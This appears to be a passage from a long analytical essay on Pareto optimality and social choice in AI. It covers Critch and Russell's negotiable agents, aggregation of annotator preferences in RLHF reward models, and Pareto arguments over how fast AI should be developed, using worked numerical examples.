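Critch and Russell assume that Alice and Bob have common knowledge of each other's beliefs when they build the agent. Each knows what the other thinks, knows that the other knows this, and so on, and neither wants to change their mind as a result. Without this assumption, one of them could agree to the bet without realizing that the other knows more. For example, if Bob has already seen the cake through a window, his confidence that it is green should make Alice less sure that it is red.

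Critch himself told Filan that real people are far from having common knowledge. When two people seem to disagree persistently, he said, talking longer always reveals some confusion or some difference in what they know. For example, they might predict different amounts of "distress" from a loss of privacy only because they use the word differently.

An obvious remedy is to have the stakeholders share information first. Critch suggests that Bob might trade what he knows for more control over the agent, though he leaves open how to design such an exchange. Sharing information makes the agreement safer but less appealing. If a conversation left Alice 60 percent sure of red and Bob 60 percent sure of green, the robot would split the cake, and each would expect 20 instead of 27. They lose nothing if the extra 7 was an illusion. Still, the bets are most attractive to people who have shared little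 information.

### Whether they would report their beliefs honestly

The designer also has to find out what Alice and Bob believe, and the rule does not ensure that they report it honestly. Another NIPS referee thought it might, since people gain priority when the model they submit predicts well. Reporting her true probabilities would be best for Alice if she wanted to maximise the expected logarithm of her priority relative to Bob's, but she wants priority only as a means of getting cake.

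Suppose that the robot starts with equal weights and that Bob honestly reports a 90 percent chance of green. Alice is still 90 percent sure of red but claims that the two colours are equally likely. If the cake is red, she has five times Bob's priority and gets all of it. If it is green, she has $0.5/1.4$, or about 36 percent, of the priority, which is just enough for the robot to split the cake. She expects $0.9\times30+0.1\times20=29$ by her true beliefs, compared with 27 if she reports honestly. The table lists Alice's expectation and then Bob's, each calculated from their own true beliefs.

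| | Bob is honest | Bob claims even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Alice is honest | 27, 27 | 18, 29 |
| Alice claims even odds | 29, 18 | 20, 20 |

Alice and Bob each do better by claiming even odds, whatever the other does. If both do so, the robot always splits the cake and they miss out on the bet that both wanted. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person's best choice leaves both worse off by their own estimates.

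Critch lists honest reporting among the unsolved problems, along with people's incentive to exaggerate how good their fallback is. Many people couldn't state exact probabilities even if they wanted to. Letting them report a range of plausible priors would be more realistic, but Kurata and Nakamura found that people who share the same range can still agree spuriously.

The theorem also does not determine the starting weights. Critch points out that serving Alice alone can be Pareto optimal, though Bob would never agree to it. As with Harsanyi's weights, a designer who cannot compare Alice's utility with Bob's needs some other way to choose the starting weights, such as a bargaining rule.

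### After someone has lost

Once the cake turns out to be red, Bob would rather have half than nothing. If he can switch the robot off or demand a new agreement, Alice can't rely on the old one. Critch and Russell acknowledge that their approach requires people to uphold the contract after its bets are settled, and that real stakeholders usually keep some control over a running system.

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, studied this problem in a small simulation using FrozenLake, a standard test environment in which an agent moves around a grid. The first stakeholder wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes every move succeeds. The second wants it to reach goal 2 and believes the ice is slippery, so each move has a 0.2 probability of sending the agent to a neighbouring square it did not choose. The researchers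 computed a policy for the mixture of these two models and ran it both with and without slipping.

In the world without slipping, the agent headed for goal 2 at first. Each successful move raised the first stakeholder's priority relative to the second's by a factor of $1/0.8=1.25$. After eight successful moves in a row, it had risen by a factor of about 6, and at the ninth frame the agent turned towards goal 1. In the slippery world, the first move failed. The first stakeholder had given failure zero probability, so their priority fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2.

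Desai and colleagues then estimated the losing stakeholder's expected reward at each point on the agent's path by running 100 simulations from that point in the world the loser believed in. In the first run, the second stakeholder's expected reward stayed high until the agent turned, then dropped sharply. In the other run, the first stakeholder could tell after one move that the agent would never reach goal 1. A stakeholder with an off switch would be most tempted to use it at those moments.

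The simulation illustrates the theorem but provides little evidence about how people would behave. It used one small grid, the agent could always see where it was, and no human stakeholders took part. One referee also objected to the name "reinforcement learning", because the agent plans from models it is given rather than learning from rewards.

A designer could reduce the temptation to quit by setting a minimum priority for each stakeholder. But if neither Alice's nor Bob's priority could fall below 35 percent, the robot would always split the cake, and they would lose the bet that made sharing the robot more attractive. The alternative is to make the agreement hard to break, which requires a court, a treaty or a machine that neither side can switch off. Such a machine would be dangerous if the formula turned out to be wrong.

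### Negotiation or separate systems

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) describes alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the right aims, as a negotiation among parties whose values conflict. It calls for better ways of settling competing interests, distributing authority and holding developers to account. The weaknesses of Critch and Russell's approach also point to a need for institutions, since a formula cannot make people share information, report it honestly or keep to an agreement they regret.

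*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) asserts that a single system cannot be fairly aligned with many stakeholders, and cites a separate paper for the argument. It notes that stakeholders can set their own targets instead, which removes the need to combine their values. Critch and Russell's theorem doesn't establish that fair alignment is impossible. A robot that always splits the cake treats Alice and Bob alike, and the theorem shows only that both would give up the split for a bet if they could.

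Separate systems avoid the need for shared priorities, but their owners still have to coexist. Critch warned in 2017 that a couple's separate robots could come into conflict over the housework, and that nations with separate military systems could end up in an arms race. If each owner expects to win such contests, they are again relying on beliefs that cannot all be right.

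## Training AI on the preferences of many people

Critch and Russell's agent needs each stakeholder's utility function and complete model of the world. Companies that train language models on people's judgements collect much less information. In the usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. Developers then fit a reward model, a function $r$ that gives every answer a number called its reward, so that the answers annotators pick tend to get higher rewards. They then train the language model to produce answers with high rewards.

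Aggregation happens in the second step, because the developers fit one reward function to the pooled choices of people who disagree. The standard fit assumes that an annotator picks $a$ over $b$ with probability $1/(1+e^{r(b)-r(a)})$, which is the *Bradley-Terry model*. If $n_{ab}$ people picked $a$ over $b$, the fitted rewards minimise

$$\sum_{a\neq b} n_{ab}\,\ln\!\left(1+e^{\,r(b)-r(a)}\right).$$

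With only two answers, if 75 percent of choices favour $a$, the best-fitting gap between the rewards is $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. The gap is the same whether every annotator picks $a$ three times in four, or three quarters of them always pick $a$ and the rest never do. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) argue that the fit suits people who make noisy estimates of a common truth, but that developers should judge it by the standards of social choice theory when people disagree because their values differ.

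### Unanimity as a requirement on the reward

One of those standards is the Pareto criterion, under which the reward $r(a)$ should be higher than $r(b)$ if every annotator prefers $a$ to $b$. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) states a similar condition for the finished model, which must then give $a$ at least as high a probability as $b$.

The standard fit meets the reward condition if each answer can have any reward and annotators compare every pair equally often. It then ranks answers by how many other answers each one beats, added up over all annotators. This is the Borda count, which violates Arrow's independence condition. But a reward model must also score answers that nobody has compared, so it has to calculate rewards from features of the answers. Ge and colleagues study the simplest case, in which the reward is a weighted sum of features and each annotator ranks answers by such a sum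 too.

Suppose the features are the number of jokes in an answer and its accuracy. Three annotators like jokes, so each one's utility is accuracy plus the number of jokes. A fourth dislikes them and has a utility of accuracy minus the number of jokes. All four compare every pair of the answers below.

| Answer | Jokes | Accuracy | Three annotators | Fourth annotator | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
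| A | 3 | 1 | 4 | −2 | 1.39 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0.60 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.04 |

All four annotators prefer D to C because D is slightly more accurate and otherwise identical. But the best fit gives each joke a weight of about 0.60 and accuracy a weight of about −0.39, so C gets the higher reward. A language model trained on this reward would learn to be less accurate, even though every annotator values accuracy.

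The annotators report only which answer they prefer. Three in four prefer A to C, and three in four prefer B to C, so these two comparisons give no evidence that three jokes please people more than one. If each joke added enough reward to match B's popularity, A's three jokes would add far too much. A is also more accurate than B and C, so a negative weight on accuracy lowers A's reward. The comparison between C and D favours a positive weight, but the two answers are so similar that the weight hardly affects how well the reward fits that pair.

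Ge and colleagues prove that this can happen under any fitting rule that minimises a convex penalty for disagreeing with annotators, given some mild conditions that the standard rule meets. Their proof uses six answers in three nearly identical pairs. Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, report a wrong value in the proof but say that the corrected proof still works.

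Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, show that the failure can still occur when the reward is not a weighted sum but a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width and suitably bounded parameters. They also show that, under certain assumptions, weighted sums satisfy the Pareto condition if the compared answers differ equally often in every direction and always by the same amount. The example doesn't meet this requirement, because A and C differ by three jokes, whereas C and D differ by a tenth of a unit of accuracy. Real answers won't be spaced so evenly, but developers can at least choose which ones to compare.

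Unanimity is rare among many annotators, as the earlier coin-flip calculation showed. Hollender and Kraiczy therefore apply the condition to a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and treat each principle as a voter. The condition then fails if an answer that is less helpful and more toxic than another gets a higher reward. This is a more realistic worry than the reversal of a preference that thousands of people all share.

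### A rule that counts majorities

Ge and colleagues also propose a rule that always respects unanimity, called *leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality*. Each answer's score is the number of other answers that a majority ranks below it. The rule considers only rankings that some weighted sum of features can produce and that respect every unanimous preference. Among these, it gives first place to the highest-scoring answer that can take it, then fills second place the same way, and so on. In the example, A scores three, B two, D one and C zero. Equal weights on jokes and accuracy produce the ranking A, B, D, C, so the rule selects it.

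The explicit requirement to respect unanimity is necessary, because Ge and colleagues prove that any rule can violate the Pareto condition if it uses only majority preferences and must produce its ranking from a weighted sum. Their rule uses only people's rankings, so it doesn't compare their utilities, but it also ignores how strongly anyone feels. Its output is only a ranking, while the final training step also uses the sizes of the gaps between rewards, so developers would have to choose those sizes some other way.

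The rule may also find no acceptable ranking if people's preferences don't fit the features. Nasipuri and colleagues avoid this by letting each answer's reward depart from the weighted sum by a small correction. They choose weights that keep the corrections small while reversing few of the pairs on which everyone or a majority agrees, then use the weights alone to score new answers. They tested this on real rankings from groups of five people, each of whom ranked four statements written by a language model. The standard fit reversed 2.24 percent of unanimous preferences and 22.71 percent of other majority preferences, compared with 0.44 and 1.72 percent for their method. Both methods appear to have been scored on the same rankings used to fit them, so the gap might be smaller for new answers. Still, the results suggest that the standard fit seldom violates unanimity but overrules majorities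 much more often.

### Optimising the effects on people

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, start from how a trained model affects each person. They consider a model that repeatedly chooses between two options, and assume that each person's utility from an option is a weighted sum of its features. A person's welfare is the average utility they get from the model's choices, minus the average they would get if it chose at random.

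The model's *impact* is the average amount of each feature that its choices add compared with random choice. If $\theta_n$ lists the weights that person $n$ places on the features and $\psi$ is the impact, that person's welfare is

$$U_n=\theta_n\cdot\psi.$$

Different settings of the model give different impacts. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, once limiting cases are included, the possible impacts form a convex set with flat sides. Maximising a weighted sum of people's welfare over this set is a linear problem, with or without a minimum welfare level for each person.

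Suppose half the queries offer a choice between an answer with one joke and an answer with none, and the other half offer a choice between two answers that differ in accuracy by one unit. The fourth annotator now dislikes jokes twice as much as before. Each model below always chooses the more accurate answer.

| Aim | Chance of choosing the joke | Three annotators | Fourth annotator | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
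| Highest average welfare | 100% | 0.50 | −0.25 | 0.31 |
| Highest average with nobody below 0 | 75% | 0.375 | 0 | 0.28 |

The first model leaves the fourth annotator worse off than random choice would. Requiring that nobody fall below zero lowers average welfare by about a tenth. The resulting model also maximises a weighted sum in which the fourth annotator's weight rises from 0.25 to 0.375 and the others' weights stay the same. Since all the weights are positive, this model is on the Pareto frontier.

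The planner compares people with one another when it adds up their welfare. If we double the fourth annotator's utilities, the model with the highest average welfare never chooses the joke. A floor at zero doesn't depend on how each person's utilities are scaled, because it compares each person's welfare only with what that person would get from random choice. A floor set at some fraction of each person's own best possible welfare doesn't depend on the scaling either. A single negative floor for everyone does, as does maximin, which Wojtowicz and colleagues also cover.

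They cite Harsanyi to justify adding up utilities, but his theorem doesn't determine how to scale each person's utilities. In their data, each person's scale comes from fitting the Bradley-Terry model to that person's choices, so people who choose more consistently get larger utilities. If Ann chooses shorter answers 95 percent of the time and Bob chooses longer ones 70 percent of the time, the fitted model treats Ann's preference as about three and a half times as strong as Bob's. Ann might care more, or she might just have paid more attention.

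Their framework also describes standard training. If the training queries resemble those the model will face, pooled training has the same total effect on each person as answering every query by drawing an annotator at random and following that annotator's choice. If the annotators are perfectly consistent and equally likely to judge any query, this amounts to random dictatorship. The equivalence holds only for totals over all queries, so it doesn't prevent reversals such as the one between C and D.

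Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated how much welfare random dictatorship loses in four sets of human choices. The majority margin is the average gap between the shares of people on each side of a choice.

| Choices about | Unseen choices predicted correctly | Majority margin | Loss compared with highest total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which patient gets a kidney | 87.8% | 0.66 | 15.7% |
| Which language-model answer is better | 74.5% | 0.60 | 26.0% |
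| Who receives donated food | 79.5% | 0.52 | 31.0% |
| Whom to save in a trolley problem | 60.1% | 0.41 | 41.8% |

The loss is larger where people are more evenly divided. In the language-model data from 2,387 annotators, maximising total welfare, standard training and random dictatorship each leave some people worse off than random choice would. Floors prevent the worst of these losses but lower average welfare, mainly because of a small number of people whose preferences conflict with everyone else's.

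These percentages are reliable only if the utility scales behind them are. For the trolley problems, the fitted utilities have an average logarithmic prediction error of 1.005, whereas always guessing fifty-fifty would give 0.69. Many of the model's confident predictions are therefore wrong, so its utilities are a poor measure of how much people care. The kidney estimates are much more reliable. In the kidney cases, people mostly agree about which features count in a patient's favour but disagree about how much they count.

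### Showing the frontier before choosing

A designer can also show people the available trade-offs and let them choose. *First-See-Then-Design* (Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues, 2026) does this for decisions such as lending. The designer plots the frontier between the bank's expected profit and how fairly a lending policy treats different social groups, based on the applicants' utilities. The people involved then discuss which policy to adopt.

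In an example with German credit data, the shape of the frontier depends heavily on what counts as fair. If fairness means making the worst-off group as well off as possible, the bank can keep about 98 percent of its maximum profit with a different approval threshold for each group. If it means giving all groups equal utility, profit falls below 75 percent of the maximum. Someone who imposed equality in advance might not know how much profit they were giving up. Policies that approve some applicants at random can also score better on the equality measure than fixed thresholds do.

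Both measures of fairness compare groups' utilities, so Gupta and colleagues' graph already relies on an interpersonal comparison. The equality measure can also conflict with the applicants' own preferences. Suppose one policy gives two groups utilities of 6 and 4, and another gives each group 3, with the same profit for the bank. The second policy dominates on the graph because it is more equal, even though both groups prefer the first. A frontier with a separate axis for each group would avoid this, but it would be hard to draw for more than three groups.

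Seeing the frontier helps people understand what they would give up, but they still have to agree on a point. If the bank makes the final decision, it can pick the most profitable one, and the graph gives applicants no power to bargain for another.

### What the comparisons leave out

Annotators' choices don't record their reasons, so agreement among them may be spurious. Suppose the two groups in Mongin's bridge example were annotators judging a chatbot's advice on whether to support the bridge. Both would prefer the answer "yes", although they disagree about what the bridge will do, so the Pareto condition requires the reward model to favour that answer. The no-betting test could examine the reasons behind this agreement, but applying it requires knowing how each annotator values each possible outcome, which pairwise choices between answers don't reveal.

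Shared mistakes are a simpler problem. If every annotator prefers a fluent but false answer, the Pareto condition requires the reward to favour it. Developers could reduce both problems by giving annotators checked facts before they choose, or by asking separately whether an answer is true and whether they like its recommendation. If accuracy were a separate principle, as in Hollender and Kraiczy's approach, a false answer would no longer win unanimously, as long as somebody judged its accuracy correctly.

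The people surveyed may also differ from the people affected. The kidney data record how respondents would choose between two patients, and "welfare" there measures how well the algorithm's decisions match a respondent's views. Guaranteeing each respondent a minimum level of welfare protects them from decisions they dislike, but it doesn't protect a patient who is denied a kidney. A policy can therefore Pareto-dominate another for respondents without being better for any patient.

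Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, see this as part of a broader problem with training AI systems on observed human behaviour. The people who could be sampled may differ from the population of interest, and those who decline to take part may differ from those who do. Participants may tend to agree with whatever they are asked, or favour the first or last option. Researchers may also lack data on what explains a choice. Collecting more data of the same kind doesn't remove these biases. Rodemann and colleagues prefer to train systems on explicit principles and use observations of people for corrections after deployment, arguing that people are better at stating rational principles than at following them.

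A defender of preference data can reply that explicit principles don't remove the need for it. The Pareto criterion is one such principle, and nobody can apply it without knowing what people prefer. Someone also has to choose the principles and judge which answers satisfy them, and Hollender and Kraiczy's result shows that the standard fit can also go wrong when it combines those judgements.

Developers can also reduce some of the sampling problems if they record who made each choice. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that, by weighting individual annotators differently on different queries, developers can make standard training reproduce any weighted average of the annotators' preferences. Developers could then give more weight to groups with too few annotators, as pollsters do. But no choice of weights can add the preferences of a group missing from the data, such as kidney patients if nobody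 asked any.

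## Pareto arguments about the pace of AI development

People on both sides of the debate about how fast to develop AI appeal to the Pareto criterion. Some argue that advanced AI could make nearly everyone better off, and others that nearly everyone would gain if companies and governments slowed its development. Whether such a claim holds depends on whose preferences count, what the proposal is compared with, and whose beliefs are used to predict the results.

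### A thousand times the resources

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, thinks AI could expand productive capacity enormously. In the talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2018) argued that such an expansion would allow futures that "more or less everyone" would strongly prefer. A later essay, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, explains the reasoning with an example in which two actors divide resources. Each actor's utility is the logarithm of what it holds, so doubling its holdings always adds the same amount of utility.

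Suppose A and B start with half each. The table shows how much each one's utility changes when the total grows.

| Growth in resources | Equal split: A and B | A takes 90%: A | A takes 90%: B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | +0.41 | +0.99 | −1.20 |
| 1,000-fold | +6.91 | +7.50 | +5.30 |

Suppose A and B start with equal holdings. With 1.5-fold growth, B ends up worse off than before if A takes more than two thirds of the new total. With 1,000-fold growth, A could take 99.9 percent and B would still have twice its original holdings.

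Taking 90 percent instead of half adds 0.59 to A's utility in both rows, but A has much more to lose when growth is higher. Suppose that trying to take 90 percent might start a conflict that leaves A with only what it had at first. The attempt is then worthwhile for A if the risk of conflict is below 59 percent with 1.5-fold growth, or below 8 percent with 1,000-fold growth. Rescaling A's utility doesn't change these thresholds, so the argument doesn't require comparing A's gains with B's.

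This argument requires that conflict would destroy the growth. If conflict only halved what A would otherwise receive, A's utility would fall by 0.69 whatever the total, and growth would not make A more cautious. Both sides must also expect the growth before they decide whether to fight, but Drexler said in 2018 that serious policy discussions excluded such prospects.

Relative to the current state, which is the essay's baseline, a 90–10 split of a thousandfold total is a Pareto improvement. But B would much prefer an equal split, and neither split dominates the other. Drexler's argument therefore shows that there is a lot of room for agreement, but not which agreement to choose. It also leaves out the disruption such growth would bring. Drexler concedes that people who care about their rank, or who fear the power of others, may not gain from having more resources.

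Whether AI development is a Pareto improvement also depends on its risks. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, imagine a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would share in any risk of extinction. They argue that fairness entitles her to a share of the benefits. Without one, she would bear a risk for nothing, so development wouldn't be a Pareto improvement. Growth would make her share cheap to provide. If the world economy grew 50- to 75-fold, 5 percent of it would be enough to pay everyone $40,000 a year.

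### Restraint among competitors

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, claims that "universal restraint Pareto-dominates universal acceleration" for the parties involved, mainly AI labs, technology firms and nations. Dasdan describes their situation as a many-player prisoner's dilemma. If the others hold back, a lab can capture the market by accelerating, and if they don't, it has to accelerate to keep up. Yet all the parties would do better if they all slowed down, because their relative positions would stay the same and they would have more time to make their systems safe.

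*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, describes the same pressure on companies and countries not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a deliberate slowdown.

Dasdan acknowledges that a lab or country that expects to win might prefer the race. He replies that a catastrophe would harm the winner too, that nobody knows who will win, and that a lead might not last. The second point is weak, because each side can still think it will probably win.

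Suppose two countries can either race or cooperate. Winning is worth 10 to each, losing is worth −10, and cooperating is worth 4. If each gives itself an 80 percent chance of winning, each expects

$$0.8\times10-0.2\times10=6$$

from the race. Both therefore prefer to race, and racing Pareto-dominates cooperation. Now let $p$ be the probability that the first country wins. It prefers the race only if $20p-10>4$, which means $p$ must be above 0.7. The second country prefers the race only if $p$ is below 0.3. No shared belief supports the race, so it fails the no-betting test.

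Dasdan's players would all welcome a general slowdown and lack only a way to enforce it, whereas these two countries would reject even a treaty that nobody could break. Side payments wouldn't help either. If the payoffs are in money, the countries together expect 12 from the race but only 8 from cooperation, so no fixed division of the 8 would satisfy both.

Agreement about the danger could persuade the competitors even if they stayed overconfident about winning. Suppose the race also has a probability $c$ of ending in a catastrophe worth −100 to each of them. Each then expects $6(1-c)-100c$, which is less than 4 if $c$ is above about 2 percent. Dasdan's point about catastrophe is therefore his best reply to the prospective winner. He concedes that it works only if the risk is large enough and the competitors take the risk into account, and he is less sure of the second condition. A country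 that trusts its own engineers to keep control may not take the risk into account.

Dasdan adds that racing would be wasteful even without a catastrophe, because competitors duplicate research and bid up salaries. In this example, the waste would have to lower each country's payoff by more than 2 to change its decision.

### People who cannot wait

The restraint claim is harder to defend when it has to cover individuals as well as labs and nations. Suppose full speed would produce a cure for most diseases in two years, with a 20 percent risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone, while restraint would produce it in ten years with a 5 percent risk. Ann is ill and expects to live three or four years without the cure. Full speed gives her about an 80 percent chance of getting it, and restraint gives her almost none, so she prefers full speed. Bob is young and healthy, so he prefers restraint.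 They agree on every probability, but neither policy dominates the other. A nation's preference for restraint therefore already depends on someone having weighed Bob's interests against Ann's.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, studies this trade-off for people who are alive today. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal. Without it, he assumes, people have 40 years left on average. If it goes well, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies. Launching now rather than never increases life expectancy when the probability of disaster $P$ satisfies

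$$(1-P)\times1400>40,$$

so $P$ can be as high as 97 percent. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

Waiting can be better than either option, because safety research may reduce the risk. Let $m_0=1/40$ and $m_1=1/1400$ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and let $\lambda$ be the rate at which research reduces the risk. Another year of waiting makes disaster less likely, but some people die during that year. The two effects balance when the risk has fallen to

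$$P^*=\frac{m_0-m_1}{\lambda+m_0}.$$

If research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year, $\lambda$ is about 0.105 and $P^*$ is about 19 percent. With a risk of 50 percent today, the best delay is 9.4 years. With a risk of 20 percent it is about 8 months, and with 5 percent there should be no delay. Faster research usually shortens the best delay. If research halved the risk every year, the best delay with a risk of 50 percent today would be 3.9 years.

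Bostrom notes that people who are old, sick or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less time to wait or less to lose. If we again assume that research removes 10 percent of the risk each year, the same formula shows how much preferences can differ between people with different life expectancies.

| Years left without superintelligence | Launch when the risk falls to | Best delay if the risk is now 50% |
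|---|---|---|
| 5 | 65% | None |
| 10 | 48% | 4 months |
| 40 | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 60 | 13% | 12.7 years |

Launching now gives the person with 5 years left an expected 700 years of life, while a 12.7-year delay gives them about 100. The person with 60 years left also expects 700 from launching now but nearly 1,000 from the delay. For these four people, every delay from zero to 12.7 years is on the Pareto frontier. A 12.7-year delay dominates any longer one, including a permanent ban, but only if all four accept the same estimates of risk and progress. Someone with 40 years left who puts the risk at 99 percent and expects no progress would prefer a ban.

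Bostrom weighs the expected benefits and risks for existing people as a group rather than applying a Pareto test, and the date that is best on average is too late for some of them and too early for others. He also considers giving extra weight to the worst off, which would usually favour an earlier launch but requires interpersonal comparisons. He suggests moving quickly until a system is ready and then pausing for months or a few years, because researchers learn most from studying the actual system. He warns that a badly designed pause could move development to less careful places, and says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

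The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the paper counts only people alive today and mostly considers their well-being rather than their preferences. He doubts that most people would accept even a 1 percent risk of an AI catastrophe for the chance to live to 1,000. This is a guess, not a survey result, but it concerns the most important assumption behind the 97 percent limit, that living 1,400 years is 35 times as good as living 40. Someone who refuses a 1 percent risk must either think 1,400 years is at most about 1 percent better than 40 or care about more than their own lifespan, as Häggström cares about future generations.

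Bostrom considers people for whom each additional year is worth less than the one before. In one of his cases, this lengthens the best delay from 6.7 years to 8.4. Much stronger risk aversion would change the answer more.

Häggström also criticises Bostrom for never mentioning consent. Häggström would require a solid majority of the world's population to agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He doesn't ask for unanimity because that would amount to a ban. But if a ban also needed unanimous consent, Ann could block it.

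### Losses that nobody can insure

Even people who expect to live long enough to benefit from AI may want to stop its development, because they could lose their income. The economist Andrew Chen models this in *Hedging the Singularity* (2026). AI agents wrote nearly all of the paper from Chen's outline, and Chen warns in the preface that its result about blocking AI is wrong as written but holds if the risk of extinction is excluded. The model assigns extinction a utility of zero and any level of consumption a negative utility, so extinction counts as better than survival. The example below therefore leaves extinction out.

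Households start with 70 percent of total consumption, and the owners of private AI companies have the rest. Each year there is a 1 percent chance of a sudden advance in AI that raises total consumption by half. If that happens, households have a 70 percent chance of ending up with all consumption and a 30 percent chance of having their share cut in half.

| Outcome | Households | AI owners | Total |
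|---|---|---|---|
| Before the advance | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Good advance for households | 1.50 | 0 | 1.50 |
| Bad advance for households | 0.525 | 0.975 | 1.50 |
| Either advance, with full insurance | 1.05 | 0.45 | 1.50 |

The total rises either way, so the winners could compensate the losers, and the advance passes the Kaldor-Hicks test. But nobody has arranged any compensation, so households face a 30 percent chance of losing a quarter of their consumption. Chen assumes that they are very averse to risk, which makes the advance as bad for them as a certain loss of about 14 percent, even though their consumption would rise on average. They would rather give up 1 percent of their consumption permanently than accept the advance.

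In complete markets, people can trade claims on every possible outcome. Households could then give up part of their gain in the good case in return for a payment in the bad case. They would have 1.05 and the owners 0.45 in either case. Both groups would be better off than under the status quo in each case, so insured development dominates it whatever anyone believes about the odds. Drexler's and Dasdan's arguments don't provide this guarantee.

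The model shows that households might block AI for this reason, but it doesn't show that many real households would. With the milder risk aversion that Chen's paper uses for its main estimates, the model's households would accept the advance even without insurance.

Households cannot insure themselves fully, because they cannot buy founders' stakes, most private shares or any part of companies that don't exist yet. Bostrom and his co-authors made a similar point in 2018 about the limits of diversification. Stock market listings help a little. Anthropic, a leading AI company, listed its shares on 19 November 2026, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

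The government could instead tax AI owners after the advance and pay households. Chen's paper considers a much larger advance that would multiply total consumption by ten but halve what households consume. A 30 percent tax would leave households with 3.5 times their original consumption, even if more than a quarter of the revenue were wasted. As in Drexler's argument, enormous growth would let the owners be generous with little sacrifice. But households would have to trust a promise that the owners might later be powerful enough to break, and no payment could compensate Ann if she died while waiting.

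### Forecasts and current positions

Estimates of the danger differ widely. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which developing AI at full speed has a 75 percent chance of ending in an irreversible loss of human control. In the surveys that Dasdan cites, only substantial minorities of AI researchers gave extremely bad outcomes a non-negligible probability. The questions are not identical, but a gap this large can change the decision about whether to wait. If research removes 10 percent of the risk each year, then under Bostrom's formula the average person should wait about 13 years if the initial risk is 75 percent and not wait at all if it is 5 percent.

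People who agree on today's risk may still disagree about how quickly research can reduce it. Gan asks when a regulator can promise both to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below about 1 percent and to delay development by no more than a year. The promise must hold at every rate of safety progress the regulator can't rule out, much like a ranking that must hold under every prior in a set. In the AI Futures scenario, the regulator can't meet both limits if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the group's judgements imply.

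One policy that can keep both promises is to put all of a lab's computing power into safety research first and develop stronger models afterwards. At the lowest productivity at which this works, it reduces the risk of catastrophe from 75 percent to 8 percent. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, including all the value in the first two years. Those who believe the 75 percent figure would probably accept that, but those who think the danger is negligible would see only a loss.

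Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that within a nine-hour period on 12 September, the four biggest AI labs endorsed slower development. On 30 November, according to UA.News, Anthropic postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for federal law to require risk assessments and independent testing.

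UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, the Chinese edition of the same article, adds that Amodei wants labs to wait 60 to 90 days before they may use a much stronger model to build the next one. OpenAI's leaders proposed a limit on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and the limit would rise as safety methods improve. They didn't say what role the government should play.

Even the industry is still not unanimous. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, rejects the call for a slowdown, and his company would sell fewer chips if labs trained fewer models. In principle, the others could compensate Nvidia with money, though they could not do the same for Ann.

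A private agreement among the labs to slow down might also count as an illegal cartel, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether it would be lawful. A cartel is usually a Pareto improvement for its members but harms their customers. Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, argues that slower development would benefit the labs financially, because each new generation of models costs more than the last. Agreement among the labs is therefore weak evidence that their customers would gain, and even weaker evidence that people waiting for a cure would.
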